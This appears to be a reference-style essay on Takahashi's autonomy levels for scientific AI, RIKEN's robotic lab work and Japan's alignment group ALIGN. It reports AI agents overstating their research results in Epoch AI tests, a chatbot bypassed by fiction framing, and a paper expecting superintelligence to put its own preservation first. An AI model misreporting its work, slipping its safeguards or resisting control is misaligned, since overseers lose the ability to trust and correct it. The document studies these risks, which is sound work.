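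In *科学AIの自律性レベル*, Takahashi modelled his scale on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. He reasons that an automatic system becomes more useful as it needs fewer and less direct instructions from people. The journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence published the work in two parts in 2025.

| Level | What the machine does | What people supply | Takahashi's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
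| 0 | Calculates | The program | Simulation, data processing |
| 1 | Searches a closed system | Search space and measure of success | Theorem proving, AlphaGo |
| 2 | Searches an open system by experiment | Search range and measure of success | Liverpool's photocatalyst robot, the iPS cell search |
| 3 | Generates and tests hypotheses in a fixed form | Form of the model, how to build the first one, and a measure of information gained | Ross King's yeast system |
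| 4 | Also searches for the form of the hypothesis | Subject and measure of information gained | Sakana AI's machine-learning research system |
| 5 | Plans the research and devises its own measures | Research purpose | A stated aim of leading AI companies |
| 6 | Chooses the purpose and carries out the research | Nothing | Theoretical work only |

A system is closed if nothing outside it can change the value of a solution. At level 2, the machine has to act on the world to find out how good a solution is. The Liverpool robot, for instance, ran nearly 700 experiments over eight days. Takahashi considers level 3 a fairly short step from level 2, because a laboratory that already has a working loop needs only a model to update and a way to plan from it. King's system compared its model of yeast with measured growth and had a robot remove the genes with the greatest uncertainty in the model,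 but people had set the model's mathematical form in advance.

Level 4 can require adding something that the old model doesn't contain. For example, astronomers explained disturbances in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and then found Neptune. If they had only adjusted the masses of the known planets, the model's form would have stayed the same. Takahashi places the testing of general hypotheses at level 5, because the machine must understand what an open-ended claim means before it can design a fair test.

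### Placing the systems of 2026

Theorem proving is at level 1 because axioms and rules of inference determine whether a proof is correct. By that definition it stays there however hard the theorem is, since Takahashi separates autonomy from difficulty. But the AI mathematics of 2026 goes beyond proving stated theorems. Anthropic (October 2026) reports that an internal model found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm with no human input. The model had to invent a method that settled an open question. Such a question resembles the input at level 5, where people supply only a purpose or a hypothesis to test, although mathematics still supplies the standard of proof.

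Takahashi had already faced this difficulty with Sakana AI's system, which proposes ideas for machine-learning research, edits and runs code, and writes a paper. Although the system works entirely inside a computer, he put it at level 4 within its narrow field because it forms hypotheses freely in ordinary language. By the same reasoning, the strongest mathematical systems of 2026 belong at level 4 within mathematics, while older provers that apply fixed rules to a given statement belong at level 1. The scale would be clearer if it rated a machine's autonomy separately from whether its work requires physical experiments.

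Another gap is that an AI research agent can have a lot of freedom and use it badly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. These agents had roughly the freedom of level 5 but did not reliably do research at that level. Takahashi puts Google's 2025 AI co-scientist at level 4, which his own programme is still aiming for in experimental science.

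### Building the cycle at RIKEN

That programme is AGIS, short for Advanced General Intelligence for Science. RIKEN divides it into projects on life science, materials, supercomputing and the common infrastructure that Takahashi directs. In his part, a foundation model chooses experiments, robots carry them out, and the results become training data for the model. His group is also connecting language models to laboratory machines. Once this work is finished, a researcher could ask in ordinary language for cells suited to growing kidney tissue and for images of them every six hours.

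Biologists use thousands of protocols and change them often, so a production line for a few popular ones would leave much of the work to people. Takahashi illustrates this with 2,792 papers in the journal *Nature Protocols*. The most cited 20 per cent receive 75 per cent of the citations, and the rest describe methods that fewer laboratories use. He therefore wants many laboratories to write protocols for robots and share them.

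LabCode is the language his group has developed for this. It describes an experiment as a flow of information and physical objects through a series of steps:

(information, objects) ← f(information, objects, parameters)

A step that divides a cell sample takes one tube and a volume as input and returns two tubes and a record of what happened. A robot can't copy a tube of cells the way a computer copies data, so the program has to track where each object goes. This tracking also makes it easier to tell which steps can run at the same time. LabCode keeps the robot's movements separate from the protocol, so laboratories with different machines could share a protocol. In a toy problem, the group trained a neural network for each kind of step and combined the networks to predict the result of a protocol that was not in their training data.

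Other languages share part of this design. *PRISM* (2026) describes XDL, a hardware-independent language for chemistry, and Autoprotocol, which covers general laboratory tasks. It also notes that existing protocol descriptions do little to help check whether a plan is physically feasible. *LabCompiler* (2026) presents software that repairs errors in a written protocol, turns it into a graph of operations, and assigns people the tasks the machines can't do.

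Ardea is a robot designed to run LabCode directly. Its arm moves along a rail, and Takahashi says the design addresses three problems with Maholo: the cost of teaching it movements, the difficulty of transferring protocols, and its complicated software. His group installed the first machine in fiscal 2023, according to his annual report to JST. He plans compact versions for laboratories that develop methods and full-size ones for a central site that runs those methods in bulk.

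Some work in automated laboratories is still manual. Tahara-Arai, Inagaki and colleagues, including Takahashi (2026), describe arranging equipment on a robot's deck as a manual task that needs expertise, and they generate layouts from written instructions instead. A researcher quoted in a joint press release from the University of Tsukuba and RIKEN (University of Tsukuba, 2025) says that automation has ignored the upkeep every experiment needs, and he wants a laboratory with no manual work at all.

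### One year of science by AGI

Takahashi has also estimated the most science that AGI could do in a year. He assumes that the AGI improves itself until its computers reach the Landauer limit, and that it can disturb and observe the subject of an experiment without delay. His chart plots the subject's natural timescale against its Kolmogorov complexity and marks what is within reach with power supplies ranging from a household's to a galaxy's.

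He calculates the worst-case computation from Levin search, which runs all possible programs and gives shorter ones more time. If the right program is K bits long and takes t steps to run and check, the search needs about 2^K × t steps. A simplified calculation shows how quickly this grows. Suppose that each trial erases only one bit, at 300 kelvin:

| Power | Bits erased in a year | Longest program within reach |
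|---|---|---|
| 1 kilowatt | 1.1 × 10³¹ | 103 bits |
| 1 gigawatt | 1.1 × 10³⁷ | 123 bits |
| The Sun's output | 4.2 × 10⁵⁴ | 181 bits |

Even the last of these programs is only about as long as 23 characters of plain text. Real researchers start with theories, databases and tools instead of searching blindly, so they need to find only the missing part. Takahashi calls his estimate an upper limit, but an AGI that started with good knowledge could exceed it, because the estimate, though generous about hardware and experiments, is pessimistic about search.

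Slow experiments are harder to avoid, as in hardware development. Even with perfect laboratory equipment, 40-day cultures allow only nine rounds a year if each round builds on the last. In the stem-cell experiment, Maholo worked for 995 hours in 185 days, less than a quarter of the time, so faster arms would have saved little time. More wells would yield more data per round, and rounds could be shorter if early measurements predicted the final result. For ageing or climate change, a year of new experiments would cover only a small part of the process, so an AGI would have to rely on existing records, simulations and faster substitutes.

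### Human over the loop

In his 2026 slides, Takahashi places people above the cycle and labels their role "Human Over the Loop". The AI sends conditions to the robots and learns from the results, while people supervise the process without having to approve every step. He describes this as human-centred research, but he doesn't specify in the slides which decisions people keep, when they should intervene or who can stop an experiment. These details matter most in biology, where a harmless-looking series of steps could produce something dangerous.

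Supervision also depends on people understanding the AI, which Takahashi expects to become difficult from level 4. An AI that learns through a robot's sensors and movements may form concepts that don't match human ones, so people might not be able to follow its explanations. Designers could require it to link each new concept to existing human knowledge, but he warns that this might reduce performance, and competition would then favour developers who dropped the requirement. He thinks collective predictive coding, a theory that treats science as inference shared by a community, might provide a basis for keeping human and AI science compatible, but nobody has yet extended it to members with very different bodies and senses.

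Takahashi also describes a worse outcome, in which society comes to depend on AI models that people can't interpret and a small disturbance causes a catastrophe. A supervisor who sees only the AI's summary may miss the warning signs, especially if the summary overstates the results, as the agents' reports did in Epoch AI's test. For now, the people who prepare reagents and move plates can notice when something looks wrong. A fully automated laboratory would lose those checks, so its designers would have to replace them with independent measurements, limits on what the robots may make, and a way to stop the machines that doesn't depend on the AI.

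## Building an alignment community in Japan

By 2024, Japanese academics and officials had been discussing AI governance for about a decade. Academics had started regular meetings on AI and society, and in 2017 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published draft guidelines for AI developers. As G7 chair in 2023, Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI. Takahashi reviewed this record at the open forum on AI governance in June 2024 and argued that it had a gap, because the discussion concentrated on immediate harms and few Japanese researchers worked on alignment.

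He called this a missed opportunity for three reasons. Japan is the only G7 country in Asia and already has a prominent role in international AI governance, it has many researchers, and global governance of AI needs people from different regions and cultures. Having many researchers helps only if some of them can find paid work on alignment.

His co-author Hayashi gives a less flattering reason in slides from June 2025, writing that Japan isn't even in the race to build AGI, which he sees as a contest between San Francisco and the Beijing–Shanghai area. He expects researchers who can't take part to move into newer fields such as safety, and argues that they can contribute without knowing how an AGI works inside. As an example, he cites OpenAI inviting outside researchers to test its o3 model before release. Outsiders need the developer's permission for that kind of work, so Japanese researchers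 doing it would depend on foreign companies.

Takahashi had taken part in the official discussion as one of the experts involved in the 2017 *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions*, though he doesn't describe what he contributed to the text. The guidelines' title reflects a diplomatic purpose. Japan had proposed international talks on AI principles when it chaired the G7 in 2016, according to OIST's *WCCI 2024 Open Forum on AI Governance* (2024).

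### How ALIGN began

The first Japan AI Alignment Conference took place in Tokyo on 11 and 12 March 2023. Its organisers were Conjecture, an alignment company, and Araya, an AI and neuroscience company run by Ryota Kanai. They planned for 30 to 40 people, according to *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*, but 65 took part: 21 from the West, 27 from Japan and 17 online. In a survey afterwards, nearly all the Japanese respondents said they knew more about alignment, while Western participants tended to find the event less useful. Some participants had trouble following the arguments because of differences in language and basic assumptions, and a RIKEN event the same weekend kept some of its researchers away. Araya later hired at least one person to work on alignment full-time, and participants started a Slack channel that attracted nearly 150 members.

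ALIGN followed, but sources give different founding dates. Takahashi's slides of 30 June 2024 give September 2024, which was still in the future, while his abstract for the same talk gives 2023. AI Safety Tokyo, an English-language group that started in January 2023, wrote a funding proposal before April 2024 that already mentioned ALIGN as a new organisation and placed its founding after the conference. The correct year is therefore almost certainly 2023. The date on the slide may be a slip for September 2023, since another slide in the set gives 2024 for the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit founded in 2014.

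It is also unclear who founded ALIGN. Takahashi's slides and Hayashi's from a year later both describe Kanai as cofounder and Takahashi as chair. Takahashi writes in his abstract that "we established" ALIGN, which implies he was a founder too, but he doesn't name the others.

ALIGN launched publicly in September 2024. Takahashi had announced a flagship event for the 9th, with guests from universities, industry and government. Shoka Kadoi, who attended a symposium celebrating ALIGN's establishment, reports that three organisations said there that they wanted to work together: ALIGN, the government's Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) and the AI Governance Association, which represents industry.

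### People, activities and money

Four of ALIGN's five directors came from two organisations. Kanai and the physicist Ippei Fujisawa worked at Araya, while Takahashi and Yamakawa already worked together at WBAI. The fifth, Hayashi, was a former Bank of Japan employee trained in physics and machine learning. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, was an external adviser in 2024, and David Dalrymple of ARIA, a British research agency, had joined him by 2025.

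The organisation divides its work into research, community building and outreach. Its study groups covered AI governance, methods for understanding a neural network's internal workings, and "guaranteed safe AI", which aims for mathematical assurances about a system's behaviour. It ran a contest with the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence for scenarios of a future with superintelligence. It also brought in foreign researchers for webinars, though the audiences were not always large. AI Alignment Network's *#2 Tan Zhi Xuan on the pluralism in AI Alignment* lists 22 attendees.

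Much of this work met a need for alignment activities in Japanese. AI Safety Tokyo holds its study groups in English and directs people who want Japanese ones to ALIGN. In July 2024 ALIGN planned to start an introductory course that Takahashi described as the first on alignment in Japanese. It may have been the first formal course, but according to AI Safety Tokyo's proposal, Masayuki Nagai of the charity network EA Japan had earlier hosted an online study group in Japanese at introductory and intermediate level.

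ALIGN's technical research includes a project by Hayashi and colleagues on when a transformer discovers a structure in its training data. They used singular learning theory, which measures a network's effective complexity by how many settings of its parameters work almost as well as the best one. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings whose error is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, ignoring logarithmic factors,

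V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the learning coefficient. Suppose a model has two parameters and its error is the sum of their squares. The good settings form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the second parameter has no effect, they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ falls to ½. A researcher can track λ during training and look for sudden changes, which may mark the discovery of a new pattern. Hayashi acknowledges that the underlying algebra is difficult even for toy models, so in practice the method relies on estimates.

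AI Safety Tokyo described ALIGN as a funding organisation in its proposal, but ALIGN doesn't seem to have had much money to give. In the 2026 survey *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, Koskinen puts ALIGN's budget at about zero and its board at six people. ALIGN accepts donations, and its directors have other jobs.

### Broad alignment

Takahashi thinks the usual definition of alignment is too narrow, because AI is changing and doesn't operate in isolation. Broad alignment extends the term from a single model and its users to a whole society of people, AI and AGI. His map has two divisions, between today's AI and future AI and between a single model and society. The example problems below illustrate the four parts:

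| | Today's AI | Future AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Single model** | Follow the intentions of developers and users, and prevent harm and misuse. *Example: a chatbot refuses to help with fraud until the user presents the request as fiction.* | Control more capable and autonomous systems, and align them with human values. *Example: an AI writes software too complicated for its supervisors to check.* |
| **Whole society** | Achieve a harmonious society of people and AI. *Example: trading programs that each follow their owner's instructions cause a market crash.* | Achieve a harmonious society of people, AI and AGI. *Example: AGIs with different owners need an agreement that none of them would gain by breaking.* |

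The trading example resembles the flash crashes that Satoshi Kurihara, president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, discussed at the same forum. Suppose ten programs each sell when a price falls by 1 per cent, and each sale lowers it by another 1 per cent. One chance sale sets off all ten, and the price falls by about a tenth. Every program does what its owner wanted, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem. Such failures are the best argument for the broad definition. They also fit Takahashi's ecosystem scenario, where the danger comes from many interdependent agents.

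Another argument concerns whose values AI is aligned with. Hayashi expects alignment for the United States and for China to take priority because those countries build the most advanced systems. Making a model obey its developer does not help people whose interests the developer ignores.

The broad definition has drawbacks, though. Researchers can test whether a chatbot helps with fraud, but they have no agreed test for "a harmonious society", and people with different politics would disagree about what one looks like. An organisation could also hold many events on law, philosophy and robots in fiction, count them all as alignment, and make no progress on controlling a capable system.

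In ALIGN's own work on the society of the future, Hayashi and Yamakawa planned to study whether, and under what conditions, a system of humans, AI and superintelligent AI can have stable states. They proposed to use collective predictive coding, the theory of shared inference that Takahashi also applies to science, and to analyse a quantity called variational free energy. Roughly, this is low when the group's shared beliefs are simple and predict its observations well. But a stable state need not be a good one. A society in which machines made every decision might be very predictable, so its free energy could be low even though people had lost control.

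Yamakawa goes further than Takahashi's map requires. In a 2024 paper, he argues that alignment researchers wrongly assume people can keep treating superintelligence as a tool. He suggests "mutual alignment", in which humans and superintelligence respect each other's sovereignty and dignity, with human-like AGI as a bridge between them. Yet in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* he expects a superintelligence to put its own preservation first. It would respect human dignity only if its goals led it to, so mutual alignment still depends on solving the technical problem of giving a machine such goals.

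This matters in Japan because many people there already hope for good relations with machines. Kadoi describes an expectation, familiar from science-fiction animation, that people can build an affinity with AI and robots. Talk of harmony may bring these people into the field, but it may also encourage them to assume the control problem will be solved without deliberate effort.

The map is less vulnerable to these objections than the definition because it separates the four problems. A researcher who says which part a project belongs to can't pass off a result about society as a result about control. The parts also depend on one another, since rules for a society of AGIs are of little use if nobody can make any single AGI follow them.

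### The 18-month aim

In June 2024 Takahashi gave ALIGN a year and a half to make alignment and safety a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan. He set no numerical targets, so whether ALIGN succeeded is partly a matter of judgement.

Research made the most visible progress. Takahashi and Hayashi wrote their theoretical papers on power-seeking and energy limits, and ALIGN members took part in mainstream conferences. At the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's annual conference on 29 May 2025, Ryota Takatsuki of ALIGN and the University of Tokyo co-organised a session of five talks, two of them with ALIGN authors. At a separate session on language model safety earlier that afternoon, Tsukiji, Kashiwada and colleagues (2025) presented *AISI国際ネットワークにおける共同テスト演習について*, a report on joint tests by national AI safety institutes. The organisers of that session included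 J-AISI's executive director, Akiko Murakami, but nobody affiliated with ALIGN.

Other groups have taken up the subject without obvious help from ALIGN. Tohoku University's *AI共生社会研究部門 [Society and AI Research Division]* lists alignment and safety research as part of its work. According to Koskinen, Shiba AI Lab has about 35 researchers, who have presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences, ICML and ICLR. Almost none of this work is paid. Koskinen estimates that, without new money, Japanese safety organisations outside government would employ the equivalent of only 2.5 full-time people in 2027.

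ALIGN's community also grew. Takahashi counted about 100 active members on Slack in June 2024, and a year later Hayashi counted more than 290 community members, though her figure may include people who rarely take part. Public debate changed less, and Koskinen says that politicians and the general public have hardly heard of the more extreme risks, even though he counts about 80 safety events in Japan over a year. He has a reason to emphasise what is missing, because he is a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo and is asking donors for $2.1 million.

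ALIGN's largest recent initiative is about coexistence with AI. On 13 June 2025, Yamakawa published an "Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto", which calls for humans and AIs to flourish together and protect each other's well-being. Yamakawa (2025), in *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*, the announcement of a meeting that July, reported more than 170 signatories but admitted that others were hesitant. On 1 January 2026 he launched the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter within ALIGN. Yamakawa (2026), in *Greetings on the Establishment of “Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter”*, invites work on "AI immune systems" and on ethics that emerges among machines. The chapter's council has a chair and 13 councillors, from fields including neuroscience, legal philosophy and wearable computing. The chapter raises money through ALIGN, and Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *Donation* lists Yamakawa and the company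 Bitgrit, whose chief executive sits on the council, as founding supporters.

The chapter shows that ALIGN can bring together people from many disciplines. It is weaker evidence that alignment has become normal research, because its mission was still unfinished at the launch and signing a manifesto does not commit anyone to doing research.

### Policy with and without ALIGN

The government had started most of its safety work before ALIGN's public launch. J-AISI (2026) dates the Hiroshima AI Process to May 2023 and its own creation to February 2024. At the 2024 forum, Murakami argued that AI changes too quickly for hard regulation and that guidelines and information matter more. Parliament followed the same approach on 28 May 2025, when it passed the AI Promotion Act without penalties for breaking it.

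Since then the government has spent much more. Koskinen reports that J-AISI's supplementary budget rose from 380 million yen in fiscal 2024 to 8.8 billion yen, or about $56 million, in fiscal 2025. The AI Basic Plan of December 2025 required J-AISI's staff to double immediately. It had 31 people in April 2026. Its near-term target was 60, and the prime minister had instructed it to aim for about 200.

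J-AISI writes guides to testing, compares standards and works with foreign institutes. It hosted the Hiroshima Global Forum with the Cabinet Office in January 2026, according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on Participation in the Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI* (2026). J-AISI's *活動(International)* lists cooperation agreements with Anthropic in October 2025 and OpenAI in May 2026. These agreements could give Japanese testers some of the access that Hayashi's argument requires. Koskinen says that the institute has not published its own evaluations of frontier models, although it announced reports from international joint tests in July 2025.

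J-AISI's priorities remain close to the ones Takahashi described in 2024. It defines AI safety in terms of fairness, privacy, security, transparency and the reduction of physical, psychological and economic risks. Loss of control could count as a physical risk, but the definition doesn't mention it. In the online discussion *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan*, a contributor argued that if the case for existential risk is sound, Japan's "agile governance", which adapts rules as technology changes, should lead to much the same actions as a focus on that risk. That would require officials to test for dangerous abilities before they cause harm, but a law without penalties gives them little power over a developer who refuses testing.

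ALIGN has had contact with officials throughout. It sponsored the 2024 forum, which Takahashi and Kanai helped organise and where Murakami and a senior official from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications spoke. But no published policy credits ALIGN with a change, and the wish to collaborate expressed at its launch had not led to a formal partnership a year later. J-AISI (2025) listed projects with five national bodies in September 2025, and ALIGN was not among them. In fiscal 2026, J-AISI took over a benchmark project from the National Institute of Informatics. Sekine (2026), in *JAI-Trust*, traces that project to a meeting of developers and researchers at the informatics institute in summer 2025.

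J-AISI is unlikely to soon fund ALIGN, Takahashi's non-profit. Koskinen says that the institute has no grant programme and that its reporting rules discourage small contracts. However, Takahashi's employer, RIKEN, is one of the institute's five partners and has agreed to supply information on the safety and governance of AI for science, his own field. This gives RIKEN a formal channel to the institute that ALIGN lacks.
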